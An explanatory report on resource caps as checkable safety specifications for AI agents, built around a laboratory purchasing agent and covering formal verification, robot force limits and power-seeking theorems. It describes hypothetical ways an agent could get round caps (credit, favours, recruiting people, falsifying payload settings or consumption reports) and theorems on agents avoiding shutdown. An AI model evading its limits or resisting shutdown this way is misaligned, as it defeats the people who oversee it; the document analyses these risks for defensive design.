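# Limits on compute, energy, money and physical reach as checkable safety specifications for AI systems

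## What a resource limit is and where the idea comes from

A resource limit on an AI system is a rule that caps how much the system may use of something measurable, such as money, computing time, electricity or physical space. People often set similar limits for each other. A company card may have a monthly maximum, and a new employee may get keys to only one floor. Some researchers want the limits on AI systems to be exact enough for a program to check before every action, or for someone to prove in advance that the system will never break them, whatever it is trying to do and however capable it is.

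A laboratory might hand its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Each month, the laboratory lets the agent spend $10,000, use 500 GPU-hours and process 50 million tokens. A GPU-hour is one hour of running one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers usually bill by them. The agent also controls one robot arm, which unpacks deliveries and may move only inside one room.

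Each of these four rules is a resource cap, an upper limit on a measured quantity that the system may use, hold or exert. The limits on dollars, GPU-hours and tokens are budgets, because they cap total consumption over a period. The rule about the arm limits where it can reach at any moment, and is not a budget because moving the arm uses nothing up. The laboratory might add a holding limit, which caps what the system may possess at one time, such as no more than $15,000 in its account on any day. It also has to decide whether each cap is hard, meaning it must hold on every possible run, or expected, meaning it must hold only on average. An agent that spent nothing for nine months and $100,000 in the tenth would satisfy an expected cap of $10,000 a month.

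A cap needs a meter, the device or program that counts use. For money the meter is a ledger, and for the arm it is a set of position sensors. A cap also needs a boundary, the interface through which the agent's actions reach the outside world and where they can be counted or refused. The laboratory's boundary consists of a payment gateway, a queue for computing jobs, a connection to the language model and the arm's controller. The cap depends on the agent having no other way to affect the outside world, an assumption this report calls effect exclusivity. If the agent can email a supplier and order goods on credit, no payment passes through the gateway and the ledger does not record the purchase.

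### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what it would take to prove that an AI system obeys a rule, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testers can find bad behaviour, but that failing to find any does not show that none is there. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want each safety-critical system to come with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, and otherwise a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges on it.

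Three components produce the guarantee. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds the system's compliance with the specification. It relies on the world model, so its proof is only as reliable as that model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved compliance over n steps, the system will comply in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the laboratory's model of its payment system has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong on each payment, a proof covering 1,000 payments holds in reality with probability at least 0.99. Over 10,000 payments, this lower bound falls to about 0.90.

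The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little. For a rule such as "never harm a person", that means nearly everything the agent might cause, while for a spending cap the model only has to cover how the gateway adds up payments, what happens when two orders arrive together, and how refunds and foreign currency enter the total. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, which a verifier can check without a world model, from specifications about outcomes in the world, which require one. "The gateway never forwards an order that would take the month's total past $10,000" is very close to the input-output kind. The verifier has to examine only the gateway, which is a small ordinary program, so the neural network that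 proposes the purchases can remain opaque. The framework explicitly allows this, since it doesn't restrict how the AI at the core is built.

The same paper ranks specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 is no specification. At level 1 a pool of people judges the system by intuition, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are relatively easy to formalize. Level 4 specifications use neural networks to tie human concepts to physical states. At level 5 AI assembles the specification from parts and people audit it, and at level 6 people write specifications of comprehensive safety properties by hand. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

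The paper does not assign resource caps to a level, although it mentions compute caps as one of the legal rules that an AI managing a data centre would have to obey. Caps fit well at Level 3. That placement is also a fair guide to their limits, since the scale has four higher levels.

### Why caps attract people who write specifications

A cap is attractive because it is a number. Proving that an agent never harms anyone requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and people will still disagree about the edge cases. It is easier to prove that the agent never spends more than $10,000, because that requires only addition and an agreement about what counts as spending, though the agreement is harder to reach than it sounds. A regulator or a concerned neighbour can also read the number and object to it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this kind of outside scrutiny one of the main benefits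 of formal specifications.

A less obvious advantage of a cap is that a system can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that score the state of the world on an unbounded scale, because they want it to be possible to satisfy the specification in full and so relieve optimisation pressure. If the purchasing agent is told to "spend as little as possible", it can always do more, such as haggle harder, cancel the gloves or pressure a supplier. An agent told to "spend no more than $10,000" has complied if it spends $9,000, and the rule gives it no reason to cut spending further.

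This removes one source of pressure, but the agent still has its purchasing goal, and if more money would buy better equipment, it still gains from any way round the cap. The paper's warning about proxies applies here. A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for something hard to define, and it may track that thing well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. Dollars spent are a proxy for how much trouble a purchasing agent can cause. It helps that nobody asks the agent to maximise or minimise that proxy, but an agent that is good at its job will still tend to drift towards whatever gets results without adding to its recorded spending, which could be credit, favours or free trial accounts.

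A resource limit is usually a partial specification. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish conservative conditions, which are meant to be sufficient for safety, from conditions that make a system safer without ensuring that it is safe. A spending limit is of the second kind unless someone can argue that no serious harm is possible within the limit, and that argument looks hard to make for a limit of $10,000.

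### From drives to throttled chips

The argument for capping resources, rather than some other countable quantity, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system that maximises expected utility (the average value of the results, by its own scoring) will develop subgoals of acquiring physical and computational resources, because most goals require them and having more usually allows better outcomes. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives" because they appear in systems with very different final goals. His example in an earlier set of slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), is a chess robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. More resources would let the robot play more and better chess, so it will seek them even though nobody programmed it to. The slides state the conclusion as a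 theorem, but the theorem is about an idealised agent whose mind is outside the world it acts on.

If the danger lies in AI systems acquiring resources, a natural remedy is to make that impossible. Omohundro developed this idea in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). In an excerpt published as *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he writes that early systems should provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these limits continue to hold. The 2011 slides have nearly the same list, plus a rule, missing from the later one, that any computation the program starts must respect the same limits. That omission matters because without the rule, the laboratory agent could stay within 500 GPU-hours while a program it had launched elsewhere used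 5,000.

These lists contain no numbers. "Only specified resources" can be read at least as naturally as a list of permitted things as a ceiling on quantities, and Omohundro's reason for the constraints is that they would counteract the drives "by eliminating the ability to gain more resources". A monthly budget does not do that by itself. An agent that spends its $10,000 on second-hand servers every month never exceeds its budget, but after a year it controls hardware that cost $120,000. Omohundro's argument therefore supports limits on total holdings and bans on acquisition more directly than the monthly budget that most people would write first.

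Omohundro also described how proofs fail. Designers can in principle impose such constraints on any system, whatever its goals, but a system with a motive to break them will look for situations in which the formal model does not match the physical machine. He cites cryptography researchers who showed that one virtual machine could extract a decryption key from another on the same computer, although the two were supposed to be separate, by using traces in a part of the processor they shared. His answer was to choose goals that make the system want to obey and also to prove the constraint from outside. He thought good goals alone were not enough, because a system may want to obey but fail to find the actions that achieve it, or may understand the constraint differently from the people who wrote it. He also thought that designers can constrain purely digital systems precisely but physical ones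 only with some probability, if only because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. By that reasoning, the laboratory could hope for an exact guarantee on the software that counts tokens, but for the arm it could hope to show only that leaving the room is very unlikely.

Omohundro (2013) meant the limits to be temporary. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* compares them to the wooden form that builders put under a stone arch and remove once the arch can stand on its own. Limited systems would help design more powerful successors and prove them safe, and each generation would need fewer restrictions.

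In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related idea "stunting". According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he divides ways of controlling an advanced AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals, and stunting belongs to the first group. Stunting limits a system's abilities, while a spending cap limits what it may consume, although a tight compute budget does some of both. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, the main difficulty is restricting a system enough to avoid danger while leaving it useful. One option is to limit the information it receives, but a strong system may infer a lot from very little. Choosing a spending cap involves the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, since a cap of $50 a month would make the laboratory agent harmless but leave it unable to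 buy the supplies it needs.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, revived the idea with specific limits. They propose AI that provably stops running after a set date, AI that runs only in permitted places, and AI that runs only while its chips receive a steady supply of digital tokens from whoever controls it. They also ask whether someone could write a formal specification of the principle of least privilege, the old computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its legitimate purpose requires. They answer the objection that nobody can yet formalise "don't harm humans" by arguing that much of value is already easy to specify. A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, presented the same examples as easy early targets.

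The largest public effort in this area is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). As of mid-2026, the programme focuses on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, with cybersecurity as the main application, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports a shift of £18 million from training specialised AI systems to these tools. Ammann also judges early international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before, and says the programme will close at the end of 2027.

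### Resources, influence and power

The limits so far apply to resources, meaning what an agent uses or holds. People fear the agent's influence, meaning the change it can bring about in the world, whatever resources it uses. The two often go together, so capping resources makes some sense, but either can be large while the other is small. The laboratory agent could use 500 GPU-hours on a simulation that nobody opens. It could also use a few hundred tokens on an email that persuades the director to sign a two-million-dollar contract, or order a $40 bottle of the wrong solvent and ruin a year of samples. In the last two cases, its measured resource use would be low.

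Power concerns what an agent could do across many possible goals. Alexander Turner and his colleagues have given it a formal measure, written POWER. An agent that learns an administrator's password gains power even if it has spent nothing and changed nothing.

In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, a cap at the boundary is a rule about outputs, while influence is a matter of outcomes. Caps are easy to verify because they cover only outputs, but that is also the reason to doubt them. A rule closer to outcomes, such as "never cause the laboratory a loss of more than $10,000", is more relevant, but verifying it requires a model of suppliers, samples and directors who might be persuaded. Anyone writing or judging a resource limit therefore has to ask separately whether anybody can check it and whether it limits what matters.

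## Choosing which quantity to limit and how to measure it

Anyone who writes a resource cap has to choose something to count. Dollars, kilowatt-hours and newtons are all countable, but a convenient number can turn out to have little to do with the danger. Five questions help with the choice:

1. Can a meter at the boundary count the quantity?
2. Is the reading hard to falsify?
3. Can people attribute the use to one system?
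4. Would it cost the system a lot to switch to something that no meter counts?
5. Does the harm that people fear grow with the quantity?

A cap that fails on metering, falsification or attribution is hard to check, while one that fails on substitution or harm may be easy to check but of little use. Whether harm grows with the quantity depends on which harm the specifier wants to prevent. For example, floor space matters a lot for a forklift but hardly at all for a program that trades shares.

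### Compute and energy

The laboratory's job queue can count GPU-hours easily, because it starts and stops every job. The count is reliable as long as the agent has no administrator rights on the machine that keeps the log, which would let it delete its own entries. If every job carries the name of the account that submitted it, the laboratory can easily tell which jobs are the agent's, unless the agent persuades a doctoral student to submit one on its behalf.

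A GPU-hour measures time, so if the laboratory replaces its chips with ones three times as fast, the same 500 hours allow three times as much computation. Limiting the number of arithmetic operations instead would fix that, but somebody would then have to estimate that number from the type of chip and how busy it was.

The weakness of limiting GPU-hours is that the agent can send work to a hosted language model (which is why the laboratory caps tokens separately), rent a server elsewhere, or find an algorithm that needs less computing. The limit is sensible if the worry is that the agent will train a larger successor or run thousands of copies of itself, because both take a lot of computing. It does little to prevent a fraudulent order, which takes only seconds.

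Electricity readings are harder to falsify because all the power the computers draw has to come through the building's supply, so the laboratory can compare the rack's meter with the utility company's. If each chip draws 700 watts, 500 GPU-hours come to 350 kilowatt-hours, plus cooling and other overheads. A rack that draws far more than its logged jobs need is running something that nobody logged. A regulator can use the same arithmetic to convert a large compute cap into chips and megawatts.

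A rack's electricity meter gives one total for all users' jobs, and it doesn't record what the agent runs on computers in someone else's building. For a single agent on shared machines, electricity use works better as a check on the compute log than as a separate limit.

### Money

Most resources have a price, so a dollar cap also restricts purchases that nobody thought to list. Spending is hard to miscount, too, because the bank and the supplier keep separate records, and an agent would have to alter both to hide a payment. Giving the agent its own card identifies which payments are the agent's.

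The specifier still has to decide whether to count money when the agent commits it or when it is paid. If the agent signs a twelve-month equipment lease at $900 a month, the gateway records $900 in the first month, but the laboratory has committed itself to $10,800. A meter that counts commitments would refuse the lease, while one that counts payments would let the agent sign eleven such leases in one month. Counting commitments is safer, but the gateway must then read contracts as well as invoices.

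An AI system could still get around the spending cap through credit, favours or free trials, though suppliers rarely give away expensive equipment such as centrifuges. The cap does limit direct financial loss, provided nobody can bill the laboratory by another route. It is a poor guide to physical danger because some hazardous materials, such as concentrated acid, cost little.

### Actuator authority

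Actuator authority is how hard a machine's motors can push, how fast they can move, and which commands the controller accepts. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes limiting an agent's speed, force and reach in hardware, whatever state its software is in, much as a circuit breaker trips on current alone. The paper is a short research agenda with no results for such limits, but industrial robotics has had numerical limits for years.

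In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work next to people without a fence. In 2025 it moved most of the content into a revised safety standard, ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions and found that the contact limits had not changed. The limits are in a formally advisory annex, but the standard now requires whoever installs such a robot to measure contact forces and pressures. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers.

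DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from the German statutory accident insurers, lists the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Some of them are:

| Part of the body | Force if clamped | Peak pressure if clamped | Limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No increase |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No increase |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | Double |
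| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | Double |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Double |

The face limit of 65 newtons is about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. A robot fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit. The pressure limit matters for edges and corners. If the laboratory's arm holds a metal bracket whose corner touches a forearm over 0.2 cm², a pressure limit of 180 N/cm² allows only 36 newtons, far below the 160 in the force column. The force limit is also needed because a padded arm can keep the pressure low and still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over.

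These numbers depend on a decision about what counts as harm. For the pressure limits, researchers tested 100 people to find the point at which pressure began to hurt. The limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the readings lay at or below it, and a robot working at its limit would begin to hurt most people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of very slight injury. The doubling for brief impacts also came from the literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact experiments that can be used to check those estimates. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a successor document began in June 2025.

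#### From force to speed

A controller can limit speed before a collision, whereas force arises only during one. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to get from one to the other. They model the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. The tissue reaches its greatest compression when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed energy of ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

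v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Suppose the laboratory's arm has 18 kg of moving parts and carries a 1 kg load. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the arm's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which is 10 kg here. The standard gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, and DGUV's test rig represents the forearm with a spring of 40 newtons per millimetre. With the doubled force limit of 320 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 1.24 metres per second.

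A bench behind the forearm would stop it from moving away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy and using the undoubled limit, here 160 newtons. The permissible speed then falls to 0.25 metres per second, which happens to match the 250 mm/s limit that ISO 10218 sets for its "reduced speed" function. The arm's speed sensor cannot detect the bench, so the laboratory has to detect whether someone could get trapped or assume that they could.

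#### Limits that do not depend on the controller

The 2025 standard has a category, Class I, for robots too weak to need much supervision. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that these robots have moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. These figures describe what the arm can physically do, without counting any limits imposed by safety software. Even over the smallest contact area in the standard's calculation, 0.5 cm², 50 newtons produces 100 N/cm², which is below every limit in DGUV's list. The standard accepts less reliable safety functions on these robots because a failure can do less harm. A prepaid card similarly keeps the holder from spending more than its balance without anyone having to monitor it.

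For stronger arms, the limits are controller settings, which someone can change. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires checksums on safety settings, protection against unauthorised changes and an assessment of cyber threats. The laboratory can also use its list of permitted commands to protect the settings, letting its agent send "move" and "grip" while refusing "change the force limit" or "change the payload setting". The payload setting needs protection because, if the controller calculates its speed limit from the mass the arm is carrying, an agent can raise its own limit by entering too low a figure.

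DGUV also has a measurement rule that AI developers could borrow. Testers may count only force and speed limits that are certified safety functions. They have to switch off any others or assume the worst case. Under that rule, the laboratory should not count the AI model's tendency to move the arm gently as a limit.

The existing method doesn't transfer to AI control without changes. DGUV lets an installer measure a few selected contact situations if the robot's path is well planned, and asks for new measurements after the program changes. An arm controlled by an AI agent may take a new path with every delivery, so the laboratory would have to test the worst movement that the settings allow or buy a Class I arm.

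Force is easy to attribute when one controller drives one arm, but the agent can still substitute a person's force for the arm's by asking someone to do the lifting. Force is also a poor measure of most harms other than bruising. For example, an arm could gently put a bottle of acid on the wrong shelf. The scope of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) includes laboratory automation but excludes hazards from loads such as acids and molten metal.

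### Physical footprint

A system's physical footprint is how much of the physical world it occupies or disturbs. One way to cap it is a geofence, a boundary that the machine must not cross. In the laboratory, the arm's position sensors have to cover each joint as well as the gripper, because an elbow can stick through a doorway while the gripper stays inside. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) distinguishes mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic ways of limiting motion. A steel stop on a joint is the hardest to tamper with and keeps working when the software fails, but a software limit is easier to adjust when the room changes.

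A geofence limits where the machine can go, but not the effects it can have elsewhere. The arm can stay inside the room and still pour solvent down the drain. The laboratory might therefore also limit the arm's load to 2 kg and the flammable liquid on the bench to one litre. If it also caps the energy that the arm can release, the cap has to include the chemical energy in the materials the arm handles. Knocking over a bottle takes a few joules, but a litre of ethanol releases about 20 million joules when it burns, so a meter on the arm's motors would miss nearly all of the danger.

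#### Which effects count

That example raises a general objection to footprint caps. Suppose someone tells an AI system to answer a question using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours in total. If the total includes every consequence of its actions, the system can hardly act at all. Ordering a box of gloves sends out a lorry, which uses 100 kilowatt-hours by burning about ten litres of diesel. Even a short email changes what its readers do next, and over the years those changes will involve far more energy than the cap allows. It also isn't obvious what "using" energy means, because energy never disappears. Switching to entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, would give "using" a clearer meaning, but someone would still have to decide how far to follow the consequences.

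If the total includes only what the system's own meter records, the cap is easy to satisfy and may mean little. The system could use much less than 100 kilowatt-hours to set up another program or persuade someone to do the work, and then collect the answer. Defenders of the cap reply that "total" was meant to include the energy used elsewhere, but this raises the same problem as the lorry example.

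I don't think any definition of energy will settle this, because the disagreement is about responsibility.

 

The specifier has to say which effects count. One workable option is to count only what crosses the system's boundary, such as the electricity a robot arm draws. Another is to count effects within a fixed space and time, such as heat released in the room within ten minutes of a movement. A third is to name particular effects, such as fires, spills and collisions, and cap each one. The specifier could also count only the difference from what would have happened anyway, but that requires a world model good enough to predict both courses of events.

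The robot standards limit named effects. They cover contact between a machine and a human body, and leave most other consequences to other rules. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* limits the mildest class of impact to 0.18 joules per square centimetre. A laboratory can test that figure because the draft specifies where the energy goes, which is into a patch of someone's skin. The drawback is that the standards don't limit any effect they don't name.

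### Spending, rate and holding limits

After choosing a quantity, the specifier has to decide whether to set a budget, a holding limit or a rate limit, which caps how fast the quantity is used. Robot engineers use all three for mechanical energy. Some controllers have a "virtual energy tank", a running account of how much energy they may still deliver to the robot. If nothing refills the tank, its starting level is a budget. A speed limit works as a holding limit because it caps the kinetic energy a robot arm has at any moment. Zanella and colleagues note that a cap on total energy isn't enough, because a robot can release a permitted amount in one violent jerk. Some researchers therefore also set a rate limit by capping power, the energy delivered per second. Zanella and colleagues also warn against a very large starting level in the tank, which still supports a formal proof of stability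 but never restrains the controller in practice.

The laboratory's monthly budget has the same gap as the energy tank. The agent can spend $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. on 31 March and another $10,000 two minutes later without breaking the rule in either month. A budget over any 30 consecutive days would prevent that, but the agent could still spend the whole sum in a minute. A rate limit gives people time to react. If the agent can spend at most $200 an hour and the staff need five hours to notice a problem and stop it, the laboratory loses at most $1,000 in payments.

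Neither limit stops the agent from accumulating things, such as second-hand servers or credit. It might pay a supplier $9,000 in advance every month and have $54,000 of credit there after half a year. The $15,000 limit on its account would not catch this, because the supplier holds the money, so a holding limit has to include what others owe the agent. Similarly, an agent that buys five litres of solvent a month and uses three has 24 spare litres after a year, though no single order looks odd. Someone other than the agent has to count the bottles, because an agent that reports its own consumption can hide the surplus by overstating how much it used.

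Access rights are the hardest holdings to cap. The payment ledger does not record them, and counting them is misleading because one administrator password can matter more than forty supplier accounts. A list of permitted credentials, with all others refused, works better than a numerical limit.

The laboratory will need several caps, partly because one meter can record what another misses. For example, a rented server never appears in the job queue, but the rental payment appears in the ledger. Free services and unpaid help appear in neither.

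| Quantity and unit | Place of the meter | Falsifying the reading | Attribution to one system | Switching to something unmetered | Harm it tracks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (GPU-hours, operations) | Job queue | Hard if the agent cannot edit the log | Good with separate accounts | Easy: hosted models, outside servers | Training or copying AI systems | What the computation is for; faster chips, if the unit is hours |
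| Energy (kWh) | Rack and building supply | Very hard with two independent meters | Poor on shared machines | Easy if work can move elsewhere | Large-scale computing | Whose job it was; energy used off site |
| Money (dollars) | Payment gateway | Hard, since bank and supplier keep records | Good with a separate card | Moderate: credit, favours, free trials | Direct financial loss | Commitments not yet paid; cheap but dangerous goods |
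| Actuator authority (N, N/cm², mm/s, permitted commands) | Arm controller, with a test rig for contact | Very hard if the arm is physically weak; otherwise depends on protected settings | Good with one controller per arm | Moderate: asking a person to do it | Bruising and crushing | Dangerous loads; whether someone could get trapped |
| Physical footprint (m², kg, litres, joules) | Position sensors, scales, stock counts | Hard with mechanical stops; easier with self-reported stock | Good for position, poor for later effects | Moderate: people or other machines outside the fence | Local physical damage | Anything that leaves the area or that the specifier did not list |

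## Whether the power-seeking theorems justify a budget

Omohundro argued informally that almost any capable agent will try to acquire resources. Since 2015 several researchers have proved similar claims, known as power-seeking theorems, which someone writing a budget might want to cite. But most of the theorems are about something slightly different from resources, and deriving a limit such as $10,000 a month from them requires premises that nobody has proved.

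### Markov decision processes and POWER

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as how much of the month's budget is left. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

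Suppose the laboratory agent must choose a supplier of test kits. Supplier A sells one kit, and supplier B sells three, from which the agent picks one after opening an account. The laboratory will use the chosen kit permanently, so each of the four kits is an end state, which the process never leaves. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so let the reward of each state be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Each kit is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose supplier B with probability 3/4.

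Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R, and V*_R(s, γ) is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a kind of average, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

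An agent that is stuck with kit A, worth r per step, collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Subtracting r and multiplying by the factor gives r again, and the average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. An agent that has just opened an account with supplier B can still take the best of three kits. The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so the POWER of this second state is 3/4. It equals the probability of choosing supplier B only by coincidence in this example.

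### What "most goals" means

The 3/4 figure depends on independent, uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker claim that holds for any distribution of rewards. The kits are enough to follow the proof.

The symmetry condition requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other. To check it, we list where the agent can end up after each action, then look for a way of swapping states that turns the shorter list into part of the longer one. After choosing supplier A, the agent can only stay with kit A, while after choosing supplier B it can stay with B1, B2 or B3. Swapping A with B1 turns the first list into part of the second. No swap works in the opposite direction, because supplier B leaves three options and supplier A leaves only one.

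A reward function that makes kit A the best might give 10 to A, 6 to B1, 3 to B2 and 0 to B3. Applying the same swap to the rewards gives 10 to B1 and 6 to A, so the agent should choose supplier B. Every reward function that favours supplier A has a partner like this that favours supplier B, and no two of them share a partner. So if someone shuffles a fixed set of rewards over the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. In the example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four kits, and 18 favour supplier B.

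The full theorem compares how often the agent would visit each state under each policy. Kit A is one step nearer than the other kits, so the two lists match only for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. For an agent that discounts future reward, Turner and colleagues require a stricter symmetry in which the number of steps also matches.

Their best-known conclusion is that most shuffles of the rewards make it optimal for an agent to avoid being switched off, if the model represents being switched off as a single end state and the agent could otherwise reach several others. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's score.

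Three details matter for a budget. The count treats every shuffle as equal, although Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Most goals don't always favour the action that leads to more POWER. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3, because for most goals it is a detour. Finally, the theorem is about keeping options open, and the paper only conjectures that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

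### Resources, other ways of deciding, and training

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources explicitly. The philosopher David Thorstad explains the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent decides how many resources to put into each region and what to do there. Unused resources carry over, and some actions produce new ones. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that always returns at least the resources put in and sometimes returns more.

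Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that doesn't care about a region loses nothing by taking a "cheap lunch" there. They also prove that if the agent can use the proceeds to do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. This holds even if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The example is a universe made of bits, some usable, some spent and some disordered. The agent can burn a usable bit for one unit of energy and use it to restore a spent bit elsewhere. Suppose the agent values usable bits at 1 point each in the region where people live and at 2 points each in another region. Each time it burns a bit in the people's region to restore one in the other, it loses 1 point and gains 2, so it continues until it runs out of bits to burn or to restore.

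This theorem comes closest to the worry behind a budget but, like Omohundro's argument, it supports a ban on acquiring resources more directly than a limit on spending them. A cheap lunch is dangerous because of the resources the agent gains from it. For example, the laboratory agent could buy used microscopes for $10,000 and sell them for $12,000 without ever exceeding its budget.

Real AI systems are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. It treats the agent as a function that takes settings, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The function is retargetable from supplier A to supplier B if a shuffle turns any settings that lead to A into settings that lead to B. If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many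 settings lead to B as to A. In the example, kit A can be swapped with each of supplier B's three kits, so n = 3, which matches the 18 shuffles that lead to B and the 6 that lead to A.

Many ways of making decisions have this property, including picking an end state at random. A rule that always makes the same choice does not, so the theorem doesn't cover a script that reorders the same gloves every month. It is more likely to cover an agent that will buy whatever the laboratory asks for. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the flexibility that makes an agent useful can also make it tend to seek power.

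In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how training affects the result. They consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. For example, an agent trained on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level, may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Only testing it on a level with the coin somewhere else would show which.

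The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. In this model, it receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it could keep returning to any of n other states for more. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of each of those n states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes shutdown no longer optimal. None of these states occurred in training, so the swapped goal fits the training record just as well as the original. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

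The proof requires rewards that are never negative, an agent that gives enough weight to the future, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The last condition is restrictive. For example, a purchasing agent that receives an unusual invoice will usually return to familiar ones soon afterward.

### From the theorems to a budget

Someone who wants to justify a budget with these results needs five premises:

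1. For most goals, a capable agent prefers actions that keep more outcomes within its reach.
2. The agent that the laboratory runs has one of those goals.
3. More of the capped resource brings more outcomes within its reach.
4. The budget puts those outcomes out of reach.
5. People are safer when the agent has fewer outcomes within its reach.

The mathematics supports the first premise for agents and environments that fit the models. The other four premises are claims about a particular agent in a particular laboratory.

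#### Whether the agent has such a goal

Thorstad's most serious objection is that the theorems don't cover which goals designers are likely to produce. A purchasing agent acts on its actual goal, regardless of what it would do under a shuffled version of it. The shuffles matter only if its designers could easily have produced one of them by mistake. That may be so, but it needs a separate argument, because counting shuffles doesn't show it. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most shuffles of the correct moral values favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

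Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He objects that the agents in the models have no such concerns, and that they are intelligent enough to overpower humanity yet have very simple minds.

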